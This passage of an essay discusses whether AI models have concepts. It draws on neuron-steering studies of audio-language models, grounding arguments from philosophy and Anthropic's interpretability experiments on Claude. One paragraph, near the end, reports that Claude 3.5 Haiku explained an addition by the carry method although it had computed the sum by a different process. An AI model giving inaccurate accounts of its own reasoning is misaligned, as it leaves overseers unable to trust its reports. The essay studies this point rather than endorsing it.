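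Suppose a neuron's average activation is 3.0 for angry voices and 0.8 for other voices. Its score for sound is the difference, 2.2. If its average activation is 2.0 for the "angry" sentences and 0.4 for the other sentences, its score for text is 1.6. A neuron whose activation is 5.0 for every emotion scores zero. The team listed the k neurons with the highest scores for sound and the k with the highest scores for text. The neurons on both lists are the shared neurons for "angry".

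For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, k was 100, and the sound and text lists for the same emotion shared about 30 neurons on average. Two random lists of 100 would usually share none, because the model has 530,432 neurons of this kind. But the sound list for one emotion and the text list for a different emotion also shared about 20. Of the 120 ways to pair the five sound lists with the five text lists, only five, including the correct pairing, gave a contrast at least as large as the correct pairing did.

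About two thirds of the overlap between sound and text lists for emotions does not depend on the label. A neuron distinctive for both angry voices and sentences about happiness might respond to something broader, such as how excited the speaker is. The match was much clearer for animals, where lists of 200 neurons shared about 79 for the same animal and 34 for different ones. In all three models and for all four attributes, sound and text lists for the same label overlapped more than mismatched lists, although gender has too few labels for a test of this kind.

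Cosine similarity, which compares all the neurons at once, barely depended on whether the emotions matched. In Qwen2.5-Omni, matching emotions explained under 1% of the variation in cosine similarity but 25% of the variation in the overlap between the lists. Neurons that are highly active for every input dominate the cosine comparison. Lin and colleagues conclude that if there is a semantic hub, it must be in particular dimensions. Similarity in CLIP's space also depends on which dimensions one compares.

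### What steering and ablation add

To test whether the shared neurons affect recognition, the team steered them while the model processed a recording. If the recording is of a sad voice and the target is "happy", each shared neuron for "happy" changes as follows:

new activation = old activation + λ · (average for "happy" sentences − average for "sad" sentences)

where λ sets the strength. The size of the change comes entirely from text. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about the emotion, and the team counts how often it picks "happy". For comparison, they did the same with five random sets of equally many neurons.

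Steering the shared neurons produced the target answer significantly more often than steering random sets did for 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label:

| Model | Animal sound | Emotion | Gender | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 8 | 18 of 24 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 6 of 8 | 17 of 24 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 24 |

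Steering had its most striking effect on recordings of silence. Without it, Qwen2.5-Omni called 20% of them "happy", about the rate expected from guessing. Steering the shared neurons raised this to 100%. The most effective set of random neurons raised it to 45%, so steering random neurons also had an effect. This may be because many neurons carry a little information about happiness, and each random neuron was presumably shifted by its own text-derived amount. The comparison therefore shows that the shared neurons matter more than other neurons, but it doesn't rule out that the others matter too.

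The shared neurons are mostly in the later layers, so their advantage might have come from their layer. The team checked this for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni by comparing them with random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer, and the advantage hardly changed. It also remained when the team steered only at the positions of the recording, not the question. The experiment shows that a change calculated from text has the right effect on hearing, but the team used both sound and text to choose which neurons to steer, so someone with access only to text could not have carried it out.

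In the ablation experiments, the team zeroed the shared neurons for all the labels of an attribute, gradually increasing the number removed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition got worse by more than 10% once they had removed 1,618 neurons, while performance on the other three tasks held up until they had removed 71,812. The task associated with the neurons got worse before the others in 10 of the 12 model-attribute combinations, though for gender in Audio Flamingo 3 this order depended heavily on which recordings were tested.

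A further test replaced the label words with synonyms, so that "angry" became "furious" and "happy" became "joyful". The neurons identified were largely the same, and removing them did almost as much damage, so they don't just detect a particular word. But removing even the largest sets in this test lowered accuracy on emotions by less than a fifth, so the model must have other ways of telling emotions apart.

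The overlapping lists are relevant only to the information condition. The interventions show that recognition relies on the shared neurons, so these neurons meet the use condition too. But choosing one of a few labels is a narrow use. A person who hears that a caller is angry can also expect the caller to hang up, wonder what went wrong and decide to apologise. A neuron could help the model choose "angry" from a list without contributing to any of these other abilities.

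The neurons respond to an angry voice before the model has received any question about emotion, because the recording comes before the question and these models process their input in order. This suggests that the neurons do more than prepare the word for the answer, although their position in the later layers fits that narrower role. One test would be to steer the neurons for "angry" and then ask what the speaker is likely to do next. If the model predicted that the speaker would slam a door, the neurons would affect more than the choice of label.

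### The model with a frozen backbone

Testing whether neurons formed by training on text alone are used to process sound requires a model whose neurons did not change when it learned to process sound. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 do not meet this requirement, because their developers started from the language model Qwen2.5-7B and continued training it on sound and text together. Some of the shared neurons may have acquired their role during that training. Comparing the shared neurons with the same neurons in the original Qwen2.5-7B would show how many already responded to sentences about anger.

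DeSTA2.5-Audio does qualify, because its developers froze its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained only an adapter that feeds sound into it. But it gave the weakest results. Steering worked for 7 of its 24 labels, and removing the shared neurons for animals or languages harmed the other tasks as soon as it harmed the targeted one.

The result for languages has a simple explanation. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, so it can identify French from the transcript, whatever happens to the neurons. This can't explain the result for animals, because 94% of those recordings produced an empty transcript. The cause may be the frozen language model or the fact that it comes from a different family, but Lin and colleagues point out that three models are too few to tell.

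The results for the other two attributes, emotion and gender, were better. Steering worked for four of the five emotions, and removing neurons impaired emotion recognition before it impaired the other tasks. Steering failed for gender, but removing only 317 neurons impaired gender recognition, while the other tasks did not get worse until 93,948 had been removed. Together with GPT-J's horse neuron, this is reasonable evidence that a network trained on text can contain neurons that later serve another sense without any change to the network. It does not settle what those neurons represented beforehand, which depends on what gives a representation its content.

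### Harnad's grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unfamiliar shapes with another, and nothing in the book connects the shapes to things like dogs or rain. Harnad thought the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rule, had the same problem, and that their symbols had meaning only because people interpreted them.

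In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that Harnad's problem also arises for language models, even though they compute with vectors instead of symbols. A model trained on text gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, but this still relates words only to other words. They distinguish five senses of "grounding". One is a connection to perception and action, which an audio encoder at least partly supplies. Another is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about. They think Harnad's problem is about reference, and that reference does not require perception.

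### Whether training on text gives the right function

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that language models lacked concepts of ordinary things because of the task they performed. He started from functional theories of content, like Dretske's and Millikan's, and added that the functions of a system's parts depend on the function of the whole. On his account, the function of GPT-3, an early large language model, was to continue text in a likely way, so the model needed to represent only words and their patterns.

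GPT-3 could often answer trivia questions, such as who was king of England immediately before John, but this doesn't show that it represented John as succeeding Richard I. It may only have represented sentences to that effect as common, which would also explain why we would expect it to repeat popular misconceptions. People did use GPT-3 for purposes other than predicting text, but Butlin holds that a use cannot determine what a device's parts represent if it played no part in shaping the device.

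Butlin contrasts this with a chatbot designed to diagnose patients. It also receives only text, but the success of its advice depends on whether the patient really has a rash. Some of its states could therefore have the function of carrying information about rashes. Butlin thinks that if the chatbot could also combine these states freely with other states, and corrected its use of "rash" to match other speakers' use, it could share our concept of a rash without having seen skin.

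Butlin's argument suggests that GPT-J's horse neuron represented something about the word "horse", at least until someone connected it to pictures. The case that audio-language models represent things outside language is stronger, because their training presumably rewards answers that are right about the recording. DeSTA2.5-Audio is a harder case, because training built an adapter that relies on the existing neurons but did not alter them. If neurons can gain functions through later use, as an old wall does when a builder rests a new beam on it, then DeSTA2.5-Audio's neurons may have come to represent anger only when the adapter began to use them.

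Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that content depends on a history of selection, but think a model can have the right history without senses. They argue that people wrote the training text in response to the world, so a model's states can carry information about the world indirectly, much as people know about quarks and ancient cities only through long chains of instruments and books. Developers then train the model further to give helpful and accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so this training preserves internal states because they carry information about it.

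On this view, Llama 3.1 8B might have represented anger before anyone connected the model to sound, since DeSTA2.5-Audio uses a version that had already been trained further as an assistant. The argument from further training does not apply to GPT-J, which had learned only to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone could be enough in a closed domain such as a board game, where the position determines which moves are possible, but horses and anger are not closed domains of this kind.

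Further training often rewards what human raters accept, which is not always true, and this weakens the argument. Training would reward a state that tracked the raters' opinions as much as one that tracked the facts, except where the raters were mistaken. Training on sound may not solve this problem, because someone has to label the recordings. The emotion recordings that Lin and colleagues used came from actors and a television series, so a speaker labelled "angry" may have been calm. A model that gets every label right may therefore represent only what an angry person sounds like.

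On this account, adding images, sound or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A network that receives sound might represent only patterns in the audio signal if its training rewarded nothing else. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states might have content that matches no human concept. The neurons that responded to one emotion in sound and another in text could be an example, but there is no evidence yet for any particular interpretation of them.

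*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. This is a fair question for anyone who hoped to infer concepts from grounding alone. But Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that grounded models understand anything. Grounding can matter without being sufficient, because a neuron must be about anger to be the part that lets the network think about anger.

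### Words that refer without experience

A different reply to Harnad starts from how words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about the person fits Gödel. If ants traced the same sentence in sand by chance, they would not have said anything about anyone.

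On the view of reference developed by the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano through a chain of earlier uses. Luke's own knowledge and experience don't matter. A language model's training text belongs to the same chains, so the model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano, and its word "anger" to anger, even if the model has never processed a sound.

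Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. On their account, it depends on whether the model counts as a member of the speech community. One objection is that a speaker must intend to use a word as others do. They reply that the intention need not be explicit, since young children refer to things without any idea of what a speech community is, but they leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that one can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature. Luke's ignorance therefore does not show that reference is possible without intentions.

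Millière and Buckner report two proposed solutions to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on reference. Both proposals make it easier for a model's words to refer, but make reference weaker evidence that the model has a concept. For example, a photocopy of Peano's name still refers to him, though the photocopier has no concept of him.

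Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers to anything. Their argument also concerns output words, which a community passes on, and doesn't extend to neurons. The chain therefore explains at most how Llama 3.1 could have written about anger before it had an audio encoder. To have the concept, it would also need some capacity of its own to think about anger.

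### Whether thinking requires senses

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that the lack of senses would not by itself prevent a system from thinking. He imagines a being that has never had any senses or mental images but can judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing about this being seems contradictory, so Chalmers considers it possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

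One such reason would be that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses, much as water turned out to be H₂O. The imagined being would then do something that merely resembled thinking. Chalmers finds no good evidence for this. He thinks the research supports the empiricism of Barsalou and Prinz only for some concepts, and that even a result about all human concepts would be weak evidence about other kinds of thinker. He adds that an AI system that did everything thinking involves except the hidden part would still be on a par with a thinker. Empiricists who believe that the senses give thoughts their content will not accept this, because in their view the being's "thoughts" about primes would have no content.

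Chalmers then gives the being the ability to read and write. It could now acquire the concept of Barack Obama, or of water, from what other people write, as we often do from newspapers. But it could only partly grasp sensory concepts such as *red* and *loud*. He compares the being to Mary, the colour scientist in a thought experiment, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room.

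The labels in the study by Lin and colleagues would fall on different sides of this line. A system without hearing could know what French is, who speaks it and how its grammar works, and would miss only what it sounds like. *Anger* is more complicated. A system can learn from text that insults cause anger and that angry people retaliate, but the concept also covers how an angry voice sounds and what anger feels like. If Llama 3.1 could think at all, which Chalmers does not claim, it could have had much of the concept of anger before DeSTA2.5-Audio's developers attached the audio encoder. Hearing might then have added the concept of an angry tone, but not what anger feels like.

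Chalmers finds it puzzling that hearing or seeing should add anything to a language model. A picture reaches the model as numbers, and so does text that spells out the same picture in full. If the model processes both in much the same way, why would only the picture give it a sensory concept? He leaves the question open, but leans towards thinking that a text-only model could have sensory concepts too, at least when it processes text of this kind.

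The shared neurons make this puzzle harder, because an angry voice and a sentence about anger affect them in partly the same way. If hearing gives a model a fuller concept of an angry tone, the difference must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the many neurons distinctive for sound alone. These might let the model distinguish two angry voices that it would describe in the same words. A test that required only the label "angry" would not detect that ability.

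## Claude's features shared across languages and images

The shared neurons in audio-language models helped to choose a label, but the experiments did not test what else their activity affected. Two Anthropic studies went further with the company's own models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions of it in several languages and to photographs of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers traced a short inference from one group of features to the next, and changed its conclusion by replacing the middle step. On inferential-role accounts of concepts, this kind of evidence matters most.

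### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet while it processed text. One feature was most active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. They then gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after deleting any English in brackets. In every example they show, this feature had a higher average activation than any other.

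The feature was also active for pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had not been trained on activations from images. The link between text and images therefore must have been in Claude, because the SAE had no data from which to learn it. With CLIP-style models, it was hard to tell whether a shared feature came from the model or from the SAE's training.

To check the label, the team had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 activations by how well the text matched the label. The text matched well when activations were strong, but weak activations also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues point out that the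 largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. This is a reasonable defence of the label as a summary of what the feature does, but it doesn't settle whether a weak response to Alcatraz is a mistake about the bridge or a correct response to something broader. The team also found it difficult to measure how reliably the feature becomes active when the bridge comes up.

The team also clamped the feature, holding it at a fixed value whatever the input. When they set it to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* presents a version of the model with the feature turned up, which kept returning to the bridge in its answers. So the feature affects what Claude writes, but the effect is crude, since someone who has the concept of a bridge can infer that a bridge does not answer questions.

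A feature for addition had more orderly effects. It was active at the names of functions (named pieces of code) that add two numbers, even when they did so only by calling another function. When the team clamped it while Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments. The wrong answer was consistent with the wrong explanation, as it would be for a person who had misread the code.

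### The parrot that says "red"

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that responding reliably to something is not enough for having a concept of it. The standard example is a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. Robert Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, divides observation into two parts. The first is a reliable disposition to respond differently to different things, which people share with parrots and artefacts. The second, which the parrot lacks, makes the response a judgement. For a person, "that's red" implies "that's coloured", rules out "that's green" and might be a reason to stop the car, but it has none of these connections for the parrot.

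Invariance alone can't answer this objection. The lamp lit up for both Halle Berry's face and her name, but that didn't give it a concept of her.

Brandom's position leaves room for perception, though. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes the three versions of inferentialism he distinguishes. Weak inferentialism holds that inferential connections are necessary for conceptual content. Hyper-inferentialism holds that connections between sentences are enough. Brandom defends strong inferentialism, which holds that inferential connections are enough if they include the moves from perception into thought and from thought into action. The paper suggests that multimodal models could fit the strong version. The bridge feature's response to photographs might then count as a move from perception into thought, provided something follows from it.

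Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) identifies a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To have the concept *and*, for example, a thinker must find these transitions compelling, without deriving them from anything else:

from p and q, to "p and q"; from "p and q", to p; from "p and q", to q

This possession condition is short and testable. For a concept like *red*, Peacocke also requires the thinker to apply it on the basis of the right experiences. The condition for *Texas* is much less obvious.

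Ned Block's conceptual-role theory, from the 1980s, defines a state's role much more broadly, as its causal part in reasoning, deliberation and the like. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use his example of the physical law F = ma. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. A student learns what each one is partly by learning how the three are related, often without being able to say what force ultimately is.

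Piantadosi and Hill apply this theory to language models. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or entirely online. It is a stamp roughly because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On their view, a model that connects stamps, payment and delivery in this way already has part of the concept, and grounding in real objects is a further part that only some concepts need. Researchers disagree about such claims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

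Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence is about similarity. For example, distances between words in a model resemble people's judgements of how similar the words are. Their theory needs stronger evidence than this, because *Dallas* and *Houston* are close together in any sensible space, but nothing about Houston follows from a fact about Dallas. They also argue that we cannot determine which meanings a model has from its architecture and training data, and must examine how its internal states relate to each other. Three years later, researchers at Anthropic did something close to this.

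### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called an attribution graph to find out which.

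The researchers first built a replacement model that used about 30 million learned features in place of Claude's MLP neurons. For each prompt, they added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce and copied Claude's pattern of which positions attend to which. They then computed how strongly each feature drove the others and the output, discarded the weak connections, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, Dallas features led to Texas features. Features for "capital" led to features that promoted naming a capital, and these combined with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

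A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the team intervened on Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

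For the swap, they ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and identified the California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In further swaps, they had to activate the features more strongly for places that were not US states.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Grouping features by hand is another weakness, because someone who expects a Texas step might group features until one appears. However, the team fixed the groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and the descriptions, and uses the same question about state capitals as a test case. It labeled one cluster "Dallas Texas".

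### What the swap supports

The role of a concept of Texas in reasoning would include inferences that lead to it, such as from "this town is Dallas" to "this town is in Texas", and inferences that lead from it, such as from "the state is Texas" to "the capital is Austin".

Inhibiting the Dallas features supports the step from Dallas to Texas. The drop in the Texas features is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method of intervention guarantees some agreement between the graph and the effects on nearby features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the output as the most important evidence. The change here was informative, because Claude still named a state capital but the wrong one.

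The swap is needed to show that Claude infers "Austin" from Texas. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude named California's capital, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The later steps must therefore depend on which state the middle features stand for. Inhibiting the Texas features alone could not have shown this, because even if "Austin" had disappeared, those features might just have made that word more likely in general. The swap result is good evidence for an inference with a general form, from a state to its capital, and the parrot does nothing comparable. It is also a modest sign of recombination, since California can take the place of Texas.

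Much of the role remains untested. A person who came to think that Dallas was in California would draw other conclusions too, such as what time zone it was in and who its governor was, whereas Claude had to produce only one word. The person would probably also notice a conflict with what they knew about Dallas, and for Brandom, knowing what a claim rules out is as important as knowing what follows from it. The answer "Sacramento" is not evidence that anything in the network detected the conflict. A better test would keep the swap in place while Claude answered several more questions about the state, including whether Dallas is in it.

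The swap also doesn't test the inference in reverse, from Austin to Texas. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail on questions that start from B. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats this failure, known as the reversal curse, as a gap in inference. None of this shows that Claude believes anything about Dallas, since the same features might drive the same inference when somebody merely supposes that a town is in Texas.

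*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) returns to a richer inference from the same study. Claude received a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and had to suggest what to ask her next. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, linked the symptoms to the recommended question. When the researchers inhibited these features, Claude's leading recommendation changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of its alternative diagnosis, a problem in the biliary system (the gallbladder and bile ducts). The middle step here connects several premises to a conclusion and competes with an alternative diagnosis. This is closer to how a doctor uses the concept, though it is a textbook case with one clear answer.

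### The same inference in three languages

If Claude had a separate set of features for each language, it might need to learn every inference several times. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three simplified graphs.

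The interventions were again more informative than the overlap. When the team replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it had been prompted. The team had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activation, so it is less clear that they work this way at normal strength. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer.

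This goes beyond the Dallas swap in one respect. The features for "small" led to one conclusion when combined with "opposite" and another when combined with "synonym", so they play a part in at least two inferences. They also play the same role in different languages, as we should expect of a concept, since a French speaker who learns English does not have to learn again that small things aren't large.

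Lindsey and colleagues also compared which features were active for paragraphs and for their translations. Features at the beginning and end of the network were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" often promoted the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages.

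### Correct definitions and wrong applications

A model can make a few successful inferences and still have gaps elsewhere. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for one such gap, in which a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then identified its own words as not rhyming.

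Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Let X be all the questions one could ask about a concept. An interpretation f assigns 1 or 0 to each item in X, according to whether it counts as a valid use of the concept, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, for example by believing that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions such that

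if f is a possible human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly must have understood it. A language model might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person does, and could then answer the same questions correctly without understanding it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend.

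*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) gives a similar account of why we ask people to explain things. An explanation is a quick test of whether someone will handle new cases well, so we don't have to watch them do it. The test is useful only if people who can explain something also tend to handle new cases well.

The experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and seven models that were current in early 2025 or before. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the team asked it to classify examples of the concept, produce its own and edit others. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

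These numbers are easy to misread because the team doubled the error rate for the yes-or-no classifications. Guessing would get half of them right, so after doubling, a score of 1 means no better than guessing, and an error rate of about 28% becomes 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticizes this scaling and halves the figures to recover the original error rates. The rates for producing and editing needed no scaling, and 40% is high for a model that can define the concept.

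It is less clear whether people would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at examples and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but that is weaker evidence than giving people the same test. Some of the questions also seem debatable. For the psychological biases, models had to decide whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a given bias, and were marked wrong if they disagreed with the experts' labels.

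The team also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and in a separate query judged whether it was one. With the doubling undone, the two responses conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded both these answers and deliberately flawed ones. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time on average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also wrongly approve its own mistakes.

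The two tests differ on which models have the defect, though I would expect two good measures of it to roughly match. The two models that contradicted themselves most, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, had two of the three lowest failure rates in the grading test, while o3-mini did worse than either. At least one of the tests must also be measuring something else, perhaps carelessness or how well a model can write a flawed answer on request.

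*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measures a related gap between how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable and how well they list all the acceptable answers. Stronger models narrow this gap but do not close it on every task. With their reasoning mode turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93–96% of cases correctly on an algorithmic task, but their listing scores were 26 and 8 percentage points lower, respectively. The gaps were 4 and 14 points on a numerical task, and large for both models on code. Under a different protocol, GPT-5.1's listing score on the algorithmic task rose from 67% to 98%, which almost eliminated its gap, and Opus's gap fell to 3.5 points. This test differs from the Potemkin benchmark, and people too can usually recognise more than they can list. But because the gap shrank so much when the conditions changed, it was probably not caused by a missing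 concept.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues similarly that, in Potemkin results generally, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the relevant circuit, or has it but failed to use it, misapplied it or something else overrode it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it begins the line that will end in it. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. A model with a mechanism like this could still fail to complete an ABAB poem if the request did not activate it. Comparing attribution graphs of failed and successful answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

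### The same task in pictures and in text

A model's knowledge can also differ between text and images. It might know which country a landmark is in when it reads the name, but not when it sees a photograph. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version: counting objects, simple arithmetic, naming the colour of an object in a given position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model received either a list of words or a picture of the same objects, and then the same question.

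For each task and form, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) that could reproduce most of the model's behavior on its own. They tested each candidate by replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt with a different answer. The selected circuits preserved over 80% of the model's preference for the right answer.

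The overlap between the picture and text circuits averaged only 18%, on a scale where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means the circuits are identical. The overlap was almost zero at the positions of the picture or the list, 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

If concepts are particular units, these numbers seem to count against shared concepts. They are less of a problem for an inferential-role theorist, who cares about the role and not which components carry it out. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether different components play the same role by swapping parts of the circuits. At the question positions, they used the picture circuit's components for text prompts and the text circuit's components for picture prompts. The circuits worked nearly as well as before, as they did after a swap at the last position,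 so the different components were evidently doing the same job. When the team swapped the components that process the picture or the list itself, performance fell to the level of random components.

The difference therefore lies mainly in how the model takes in the picture. Activations at picture positions gradually grew closer to those for the corresponding text, but only in late layers, after the model had already passed information from the picture positions to the question positions. To see whether this delay caused errors, the team copied the late activations back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between pictures and text. The same procedure usually helped less with text, so the extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

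Performance on facts about people and landmarks improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. This task is the most like the Golden Gate case, in which a shared feature should let the model apply what it has learned from text to a photograph. A feature that responds to both text and pictures is of little use if it responds to the picture too late for the inference. These were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for Claude. The same comparison on Claude would show whether its bridge feature lets it draw the same inferences from a photograph of the bridge as from the name.

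### Whether every inference counts

If a concept's role includes all the inferences it enters into, then two people who differ in any of those inferences have different concepts. Someone who learns that Austin has a large bat colony would acquire a new concept of Austin, and with it a new concept of Texas. No two people would share a concept, and no model would share one with us. This objection from holism is the inferential version of the one Fodor and Lepore raised against similarity spaces.

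Peacocke replies that only a few inferences belong to the possession condition, and the rest are just things a thinker may believe. This works well for *and*. For *Texas*, someone must say which inferences are essential, and W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates what belongs to a word's meaning from what people merely believe about its object. Being a US state, for example, seems not to be part of the concept of Texas, since people had the concept in 1840, before it became one.

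An example from Piantadosi and Hill suggests a different reply. When people discovered that water is H₂O, their concept of water, which already had meaning, became richer by connecting to *hydrogen* and *oxygen*. If concepts can grow in this way, two thinkers can share a concept as long as its roles in their thinking overlap enough for their purposes. The roles need not be identical, so there may be no exact answer to whether Claude has *our* concept of Texas. But roles are somewhat easier to compare than positions in a space, because one can list the inferences that people and a model share and the ones on which they differ.

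The choice between these replies affects how much the Dallas experiment can show. If the condition for possessing a concept is short, researchers could in principle test all of it. On the graded view, each further inference that survives an intervention adds a little evidence, and nobody can say in advance how many would be enough to establish possession.

### Drawing an inference and being answerable for it

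Brandom would object more fundamentally that all these experiments show only what the network does, while a concept also concerns what someone *ought* to do. For Brandom, a person who applies a concept takes on a responsibility to draw the consequences, find reasons, and give up whatever is incompatible with the new judgement. Other people keep track of these commitments and hold the person to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models and distinguishes contributing to communication from taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, Claude had no commitments, so swapping Texas for California changed only its output.

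An example from Lindsey and colleagues seems to give Brandom's complaint only limited support. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum roughly while another works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one, which was not the process it had used. But a reason can justify a claim without describing what caused it, and carrying the one does justify 95. People, too, often explain their judgements by processes that did not produce them.

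The self-contradictions in the Potemkin study are more damaging. GPT-4o gave examples of concepts and then, in separate queries, often denied that they were examples. A person who did this could be reminded of their first answer and asked to choose, but the model's second query contained no record that the first answer was its own. Within a single conversation, a model can often withdraw a claim when someone points out a conflict, which is at least the behaviour that Brandom describes. Brandom and his critics will disagree about whether this amounts to *being* responsible or only to producing the text of a responsible person.

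One reply is that full membership in a linguistic community requires answerability, but having a concept requires less. A three-year-old who says that the dog is hungry has the concept of a dog, even though we hold small children to their claims only loosely. On Block's theory, and in Piantadosi and Hill's application of it, having a concept requires only causal roles, which interventions can test.

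This reply faces a problem that Saul Kripke raised in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). People are disposed to make mistakes when they add large numbers. If their dispositions alone determined what they meant by "plus", those mistakes would be correct answers about a slightly different function. A purely causal account needs a way to distinguish the dispositions that belong to the concept from those that are errors in using it.

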